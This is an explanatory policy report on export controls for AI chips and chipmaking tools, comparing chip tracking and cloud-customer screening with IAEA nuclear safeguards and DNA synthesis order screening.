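The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would pressure suppliers on a timetable. Its main provisions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, would ban sales to anyone in China of DUV immersion machines, the kind that Chinese factories use for their best chips. They would also restrict equipment and services for all factories of five named Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and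 the chipmaker SMIC. Lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying tools for older factories and later moving them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

The procedure has four steps:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, federal agencies identify the equipment and factories that the act covers.
2. American officials negotiate with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries for equivalent controls. They have 150 days from enactment.
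3. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If an ally still hasn't adopted equivalent controls, the Commerce Department extends American controls to that country's companies through the foreign direct product rule.

Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, adds that under the Senate version, the last step requires a finding that diplomacy is exhausted and that further delay would materially harm national security.

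The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had yet to pass that bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The negotiators had also softened the terms on servicing, so that foreign companies would need American permission to maintain restricted tools instead of being banned outright. If the President signed the bill at the end of December, the allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

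The Dutch government wants to stop it. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said so during a visit to Beijing in November, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The European Commission also objects. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Japan's Tokyo Electron depends even more on Chinese customers. These sales help pay for the research that keeps both companies ahead of Chinese toolmakers.

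Critics also expect the act to speed up the search for substitutes. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and the Hindustan Times concludes that the act would harm Western firms while doing little to slow China. But that growth began under the present controls, so the act would only add to China's existing effort to replace foreign tools. Industry insiders estimate that when Chinese factories make advanced chips with older lithography tools, about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so the factories need twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. New DUV machines are therefore valuable to China, and denying them would limit its output until Chinese firms can build good ones.

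The ban on new sales would leave the roughly 340 existing machines running. Limits on servicing would affect those machines more, because they need regular maintenance and parts. The softer terms could still reduce Chinese output if American officials refuse most requests. But refusals might lead Chinese owners to hand the machines to a local company that takes them apart to learn how they work.

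A supplier that joins under threat may enforce the rules half-heartedly or design American parts out of its products. ASML would find it very hard to remove American parts in the short term, since it makes important light sources in San Diego. The risk is larger over ten years, and removing those parts would weaken the foreign direct product rule for every later use.

### Proposals for a wider bargain

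Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would regulate the training of the most capable models, and an international AI agency would certify those whose regulation met common standards. Members would export advanced chips only to certified countries. A buyer would know what it had to do to get chips, and an unfriendly government could not move it to a lower tier without a reason. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system in which members would also refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The threat of an import ban would put pressure on a country that makes its own chips, which a chip embargo can't do.

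Both plans offer buyers less than the nuclear treaty did. A state that renounced the bomb could still have reactors and electricity, and it was safer because its neighbours had renounced the bomb too. Under a chip agreement, the leading countries would keep building the most capable models while others accepted inspection in return for access to ordinary computing. That might satisfy a country with no plans to train leading models, but it would satisfy China only if the rules also restrained American companies.

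*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at MIRI, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would put AI chips in monitored facilities and ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times that many. Both countries would accept the same limits, which avoids the inequality of the nuclear treaty, but they would still have to agree on who moves first, the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. The United States has more chips, so it would want proof of Chinese compliance before stopping, and China would want the United States to stop before China opened its data centres to inspectors.

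The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states requires much less. It comes closest to relying on the kind of common interest that held the Nuclear Suppliers Group together, and it doesn't require China to accept permanent inferiority. But because the plan also depends on protecting model weights, Chinese and American developers would have to agree to withhold the same models.

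Talks between the United States and China have not produced binding commitments on any of these subjects. In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, and the Chinese statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The announcements set no limits on chips, training runs or the release of weights. Two months later, the United States tightened its rules on rented chips.

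The two governments have bargained more concretely over trade. As part of a truce in late 2025, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

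## Counting the controlled items and checking their location

Buyers who accept a regime's conditions can still break them, so officials need a way to check whether the supplied items are still where they should be. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material since around 1960, and several proposals for tracking chips borrow from its methods.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA calls its accounts, inspections and instruments *safeguards*. For most states the procedure has five parts:

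1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes each facility, including its layout and how material flows through it.
2. The IAEA divides the facility into areas and picks the points where the operator must measure everything that enters or leaves.
3. About once a year, the operator measures the whole stock. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras reveal whether anyone has opened a container or moved it.
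5. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find and investigate any difference.

The central calculation is a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result should be zero, apart from measurement error. To decide how large a difference matters, the IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. Its safeguards glossary lists this quantity for each material, along with the time a prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The detection goals in the last column come from the glossary's 2001 edition and apply where the agency has not ruled out secret nuclear activity.

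| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

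A well-prepared state could therefore finish the metal parts before the next inspection was due. It would still have to assemble the weapon.

Measurement error limits how well the accounts can reveal missing material. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If that 1% is one standard deviation, and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of cases, about 260 kg would have to be missing for them to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss from the balance alone. Monthly balances reduce the error in each balance to about 7 kg. That helps detect a sudden theft, but an operator who removes a little at a time can still stay within the error. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals and cameras.

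Operators can also deceive inspectors directly. The IAEA's list of methods includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors leave.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given wider powers by the UN Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors had learned little about it from the earlier accounts because most of the programme used material and equipment that Iraq had never declared. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, attribute the failure partly to the IAEA's reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities.

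In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states may add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may go to any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there. They can also take swabs, which may pick up traces of undeclared enrichment.

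In 2024, 137 states had the protocol in force, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material. Even with the protocol's wider powers, the IAEA needs much more evidence to show that a country has no undeclared material than to check what the country has declared.

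### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 but still allowed ordinary inspections. These broke down when Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In its last estimate, the IAEA put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June. It contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency cannot establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

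By November 2026 the situation had hardly improved. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities. The agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. Its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, as Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit, and the bombing prevented the visit. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while its facilities face the threat of further attack, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

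Seventeen months without a measurement is far longer than the one-month goal for this kind of material. The gap doesn't show that Iran has made bomb parts, since the conversion times assume working plants and the bombing may have destroyed Iran's. But nobody can calculate the balance without measuring the closing stock. A count of chips would fail in the same way if a government shut the inspectors out.

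### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Each one has a serial number and is either present or missing, so the count has no measurement error. It is harder to know how many chips there should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record what companies have shipped over the years, not what a data centre holds today. Only data centres in one approval programme have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

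Chips also leave the stock for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, owners of a million chips would replace 4,500 a year. If officials don't ask what happened to the old ones, a smuggler can report working chips as scrap.

If 1% of a stock of a million H100-class chips goes missing, that is 10,000 chips. Their combined TPP is about thirteen times the 12,000,000 allowed without a licence to data centres serving Chinese companies. An owner running all of them at 40% of peak speed could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months.

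Inspectors don't have to look at all million chips to discover that some are missing. If a share *f* is missing and they check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *f* = 0.01, this reaches 95% at *n* = 299, so about 300 checks are enough. The number would be almost the same for a stock of 100,000, but it rises quickly if officials want to detect a smaller loss.

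| Chips missing from a million | What they could do | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Repeat GPT-4's training in two months | About 300 |
| 760 | Form a cluster at the 12,000,000 TPP limit | About 3,900 |
| 30 | Run one copy of a large model | About 95,000 |

Random checks can therefore protect against the loss of a large training cluster at a modest cost, but not, realistically, against the loss of enough chips to run a downloaded model. They also test only the chips on the list, so officials with a perfect register of exported chips could still miss a data centre full of Chinese-made ones, much as inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared buildings.

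### Why announced visits fail

The calculation assumes that the owner can't change what is in the building after learning which chips the inspectors will check. Suppose a company has ten sites that should each hold 1,000 chips, but has sold ten from each. If it learns a week ahead which site the inspectors will visit, it only needs to move ten chips there from the others. The inspectors can visit every site in turn and find 1,000 chips each time, although 100 are missing in total.

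Checking serial numbers makes it harder to pass an inspection with borrowed chips, because their numbers won't match. But an owner with enough time can change the labels or build dummies. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working copies of servers with the correct serial-number stickers. If dummies fool inspectors half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks, and if dummies always fool them, no number of checks is enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works. An inspector can also have a running chip sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, and a copied sticker can't produce that signature.

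Inspectors can overcome the problem of advance notice by arriving unannounced, or by counting at all of a company's sites on the same day. Avellar and Grunewald also propose *random return requests*. Officials would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Three hundred such requests a year would be a small burden compared with 4,500 routine replacements. A smuggler could meet the deadline by flying a chip from southern China to Malaysia in an afternoon, but doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky.

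### Comparing the methods

Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods they think officials could introduce within about a year. Their ratings are based on judgement rather than tests. The last column lists weaknesses, most of which they acknowledge.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Costs a lot of staff time, and dummies may fool inspectors |
| Live video inspection | Medium | The owner may stage the scene or use AI to fake the video |
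| Company documents and signed statements | Low | The company can forge them |
| Random return request | High | The owner may swap serial numbers or fly the chip back |
| Location signal | High | It works only when the chip is on and connected |

A signed statement has some value, because a company that lies in one gives prosecutors a clearer case. But it adds little information about a buyer who already intends to break the law.

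Location signals are the only method here that could cover every connected chip continuously. A trusted computer at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures the round-trip time *t*. If signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can't be farther away than

*d* = *vt* ÷ 2.

Light covers about 200 km a millisecond in optical fibre, so if a signal takes no more than 2 milliseconds to travel from a landmark to a chip and back, the chip is within 200 km of that landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between them would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Each reply time gives a circle around a landmark, and with several landmarks officials can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

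Internet traffic rarely takes a straight path, so landmarks first measure the delays between one another and use these to convert time into distance. This gives a smaller circle than the physical limit does, but an owner with a private, unusually direct cable can make a distant chip look closer than it is.

The published accuracy figures are good enough to identify most countries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical proposal informed by interviews with seven professors, cites a 2022 test that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 test with similar accuracy in the United States using 450. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA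 Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The European and American tests took place in regions with dense networks, so they are weak evidence about accuracy in countries such as Malaysia. Officials would also need more landmarks near sensitive borders, such as the one between Taiwan and China.

Mistakes in the landmark data can produce false results too. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 computers that replied gave a physically impossible reading because its operator had registered the wrong location. The software could discard that reading because it was inconsistent with the others. A system that used only one landmark per chip might have wrongly flagged an honest owner.

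Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its secret key and use it to make a computer in Malaysia answer location checks for a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method was up to 100% accurate, but only in small-scale tests.

The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. But their "high" rating seems generous, because a smuggler can keep a chip from replying. A missing reply is useful evidence only if owners have to explain it, and officials need inspectors to follow up. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using signals for continuous checks, with video or site visits when something looks wrong.

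### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach it to the same pending defence bill as the MATCH Act, but had not released the final text.

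The act doesn't necessarily require location signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company attestations and signals. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could satisfy the act with a method that Avellar and Grunewald rate "low".

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader without legal training, identifies two weaknesses in the Act's March text. Audits need only be "periodic", so officials may announce them in advance. The department also has a year to require a checking mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the final text keeps that deadline and the President signs it at the end of December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might take until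 the end of 2030. The department may also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but it doesn't have to, and without one inspectors have no list from which to draw a random sample.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had never put it in writing. Newsroom America reported that NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm this.

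On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Martin (2026) adds in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

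Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA did not give a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for customers who refuse. It also reports that only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support the signed messages the software relies on. Older chips such as the H100 can send ordinary operating data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have already demonstrated location signals on H100s. This suggests that older chips could take part with a software update.

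The association's claim that tracking may be infeasible now looks weak, since a chipmaker could hardly impose a tool on its foreign customers if the tool can't work. Calling it "untested" is fairer, because checking 100,000 chips whose owners cooperate doesn't show that the system would withstand a government trying to defeat it. The industry also worries that, even if tracking works, foreign customers may distrust chips that report to an American company. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of NVIDIA's products. To limit this problem, the March text states that the act doesn't require kill switches or *geofencing*, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

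### Checking what the chips do

A location signal shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. Customers may accept this method more easily because their data stay private. But the signal wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in its approved data centre in Malaysia to train a model. The November 2026 rule concerns this kind of use, so location tracking alone can't enforce it.

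Avellar and Grunewald suggest two checks on use that don't require access to a customer's code or data. In one, an auditor compares the customer's declared purpose with its business records. The auditor would question a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips, but not a front company with a plausible business. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "low".

The other is a *compute provisioning audit*, in which the cloud company calculates each customer's computing use from the number of chips, the speed they achieved and how long they ran. The auditor can compare the figure with bills and electricity use. A customer could split its work among several cloud companies to stay below a limit, so the companies would have to share information, as banks do to catch fraud. The audit reveals how much computing a customer does, which some companies would regard as a commercial secret,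 but it keeps the model private. It can't distinguish training a model from running one.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious scheme that could make that distinction for large training runs. Chips would occasionally record a short mathematical fingerprint of the weights they are processing. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run to a computer that both sides trust. That computer would repeat small parts of the run, check that the results match the fingerprints, and report to the inspector only whether the developer had kept to the rules. The weights and training data would stay secret. The scheme is much further from use than a billing audit because it needs new chip software and a computer that rival governments both trust.

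## Screening customers and orders

Inspections and location signals apply to items that buyers already have, but many users never own the controlled item. A biologist sends a sequence to a company that owns DNA synthesis machines, and an AI developer rents chips in somebody else's data centre. If the know-how is public, the company selling the service may be the last one able to refuse the order. It can check who the customer is and what the customer wants made or computed.

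### How a DNA company screens an order

A customer orders DNA by uploading a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. A company that screens carefully then does the following:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genes and finds the closest matches.
2. If a close match belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, a biologist examines the order.
3. The company checks the customer's name, institution and delivery address, and looks for the customer on government lists of prohibited buyers.
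4. If the sequence is a real concern, the company asks what it is for and may want proof that the institution has approved the work.
5. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

The second step takes an expert because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. These shared genes cause far more false alarms than chance matches do, because there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of 50 letters and two unrelated ones will almost never be identical.

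Several large makers of synthetic DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members follow a common screening protocol. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Membership is voluntary, so a company that finds screening too expensive can stay out.

The US government's own voluntary guidance, published in 2010, recommended checking orders of 200 letters or more. The government lowered the minimum to 50 in 2023. The British government's voluntary guidance of October 2024 also uses 50. A lower minimum covers more orders, but a reviewer has less information about where a short piece came from.

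### How often problematic orders get through

In 2006, three years before the consortium existed, a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and received it at a London flat. A later and much larger test suggests that voluntary screening had not solved the problem. With the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them.

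Selling the fragments was legal, and turning them into a virus takes considerable skill. The test therefore measured how carefully companies screen, and is only weak evidence of how easily someone could make the virus. It also covered only one pathogen. Still, 36 of 38 is too many to attribute to a few careless firms.

The software also has weaknesses. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that screening programs often missed. Developers then updated the programs, which caught about 97% of the versions the team judged most likely to work. The team made none of the toxins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have been dangerous.

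Better software would help detect altered toxins, but the influenza virus was already well known. For known threats, governments would probably gain more by requiring companies to screen orders and then sending test orders to check that they do.

### From guidance towards a duty

The United States first tried to promote screening through conditions on federal research funding. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA only from providers that attested to screening orders and customers. The requirement took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the August deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for replacing voluntary attestation with enforcement and creating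 a way for providers to share information about suspicious customers.

A funding condition rewards companies that screen, since universities are large customers. But it doesn't bind buyers who use private money, as someone planning an attack probably would. Only a legal duty on sellers to screen covers those buyers. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the Commerce Department to impose one. The European Commission had proposed a duty to screen in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

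### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA. The laboratory gets it sooner and keeps its sequences private, but no outside company reviews each order. A screening regime designed for a limited number of service companies then has to cover every laboratory that owns a machine.

Benchtop machines have so far made mostly short pieces of DNA. In *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter, Yassif and Isaac expected the machines to make double-stranded DNA of 5,000 to 7,000 letters, long enough for most single genes, within two to five years.

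The maker of the machine can replace some of the lost checks. It can screen buyers before the sale and design the machine to check each sequence before making it. If the machine works only with the maker's own supplies, the maker can also screen the owner each time they order more chemicals. Each of these checks is weaker than screening by a service company, because the owner can try to disable the machine's checks and a second-hand buyer may never deal with the maker. The American framework of 2024 covered makers of benchtop machines for this reason.

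### How renting chips became a gap

The US Bureau of Industry and Security took the position in January 2009 that export controls did not cover rented computing, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

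This mattered little until the United States restricted AI chips. In October 2023 the bureau barred unlicensed exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule didn't state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled onwards, so the import figures don't show how much computing Chinese companies rented.

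In May 2025 the bureau warned that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The act would add remote access to the export control law. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, argued in June that the bureau could not require a licence for remote access without it.

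The Senate didn't act, but the bureau issued a rule on 16 November. In its announcement, the bureau describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. A company that challenges the rule in court could cite both the bureau's 2009 advice and its earlier support for the bill.

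### Who needs a licence

Under the main provision, anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chip is going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. There are no licence exceptions, and officials decide each application on its merits.

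The rule can apply to a data centre in any foreign country, including a close ally. National Law Review points out that data centres inside the United States are outside the rule, because nobody has exported the chips in them. The rule therefore wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas, even though the company would need a licensed supplier to rent the same chips in Norway. American officials can investigate a data centre in Texas much more easily than one abroad, but the new licence requirement gives them no advance notice of its customers.

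"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the rule by avoiding questions. The bureau expects the seller to collect the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to produce them. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

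Suppose a server maker sells to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents chips to a company in Singapore with a parent in Beijing. The server maker never deals with the Singapore company, but it still has to obtain the data centre's records and check whether they trace the company's ownership to Beijing. It also has to ask whether the data centre's customers train or supply models for Chinese companies, since that computing counts too.

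### Chips that become controlled later

If a data centre starts giving covered companies more computing than permitted after the chips arrive, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips haven't moved. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original shipment. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about this, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

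Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. ByteDance's access to chips in Norway, at about six times the limit, looks like it will need one. The bureau's most direct threat against a data centre that continues without a licence is to restrict its future supply of chips. That is serious for a company that plans to expand, but much less so for one that already has the chips it wants.

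ByteDance might try to use the exclusion for *commercial recommender systems*, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and social media apps. The computing must serve only these systems, and the parties must file reports. The exclusion doesn't cover any system that generates new text, images, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. The exclusion exempts an ordinary business use that poses little danger, but the same chips can train a language model the next day. To know whether the reports are true, officials would need some way to check how customers use the chips.

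### A second test based on share

The bureau also reinterpreted the October 2023 rule. It now holds that chips have always been "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing. This test has no minimum size, so it can apply to a small data centre below the new limit. The examples below use H100s and assume a single Chinese customer.

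| Chips in the data centre | Chips the customer rents | Total TPP rented | Share | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | 2023 rule |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 80% | Both |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 5% | 2026 rule |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 35% | Neither |

The last row shows how a Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips without anyone applying for a licence.

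According to Holland & Knight, the bureau tells companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly to disclose their violations voluntarily. Penalties would punish these companies for following the bureau's own 2009 advice and give others less reason to rely on such advice. The new limit avoids this problem because it applies from November and gives existing services time to seek a licence.

### Screening chip designs

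The rule also requires chip factories to screen orders, in a process similar to DNA screening. A customer sends the factory a design file, and the factory makes the chip. A Chinese company unable to buy AI chips might design its own and have them made in Taiwan.

The factory must presume that certain advanced designs are for controlled AI chips. It can sometimes overcome that presumption by investigating, but not if the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country. Factories and packaging companies need a licence to ship the most advanced chips for any designer the bureau hasn't approved or authorised. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised", so those without individual approval face immediate disruption. A factory has far fewer customers than a DNA company and works with each for months, so it should have more opportunity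 to find out who they are.

### False alarms and cost

False alarms are a bigger problem for DNA companies because dangerous orders are so rare. Let *b* be the share of orders that are malicious, *d* the share of those that screening flags, and *a* the share of honest orders that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged orders that are malicious is

*bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them malicious. If screening flags 90% of the malicious orders and 1% of the rest, reviewers must check about 10,000 orders, of which nine are malicious. A reviewer who sees about a thousand harmless orders for every malicious one may start approving orders too quickly.

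The review can also cost more than the order earns. A gene of a thousand letters sells for roughly $100 or less, which might not pay for an hour of a biologist's time. Free software, such as the programs offered by the Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science and the non-profit SecureDNA, has reduced the cost of the first comparison. Following up a match still costs money, which gives careless companies a price advantage.

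Cloud companies have fewer and richer customers to check. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a customer at the 12,000,000 TPP limit spends about $13 million a year. A cloud company can afford several thousand dollars to investigate a customer of that size. Small customers matter less, unless several of them are fronts for the same company.

Ownership checks will still raise false alarms. A European start-up with a Chinese investor may have to show that the investor doesn't control it. A supplier may prefer to turn the start-up away, because it bears the penalty for a wrong approval but loses only one sale by a wrong refusal. Officials could reduce these mistaken refusals by publishing examples of ownership structures they accept.

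### Privacy

Screening a DNA order can expose a customer's confidential work, such as an unpublished discovery or a drug that a company hasn't patented. SecureDNA uses a cryptographic method to compare the order with a list of hazards without revealing the order to SecureDNA or the list to the company making the DNA. Keeping the list private is also useful because a public list would help people evade screening.

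A cloud company can apply the American limit mostly by learning who its customers are and how many chips they use, without reading their code or data. But the rule requires a data centre to show records of its customer checks to chip and server sellers, some of which may also supply its competitors. Local privacy law or a contract might forbid this. The data centre would then be "unable" to provide the records, and the presumption against the seller would apply even if every customer were harmless. Sellers could instead accept a report from an independent auditor, if the bureau agreed that this was enough.

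### The supplier that doesn't screen

A few strict companies can't keep dangerous DNA from a buyer if other companies are lax, because the buyer can try several and needs only one to accept the order. If each of ten companies independently had a 90% chance of refusing, at least one would accept about 65% of the time. Companies also can't take back DNA after delivering it.

A Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips for months, so a lax data centre with a few hundred is of limited use. Officials who discover the arrangement partway through can still end it and stop the rest of the training. The November rule can also pressure data centres to screen customers by cutting off new chips to those that refuse. That pressure depends on only a few companies making good AI chips, and it would weaken if data centres could get enough Chinese chips instead.

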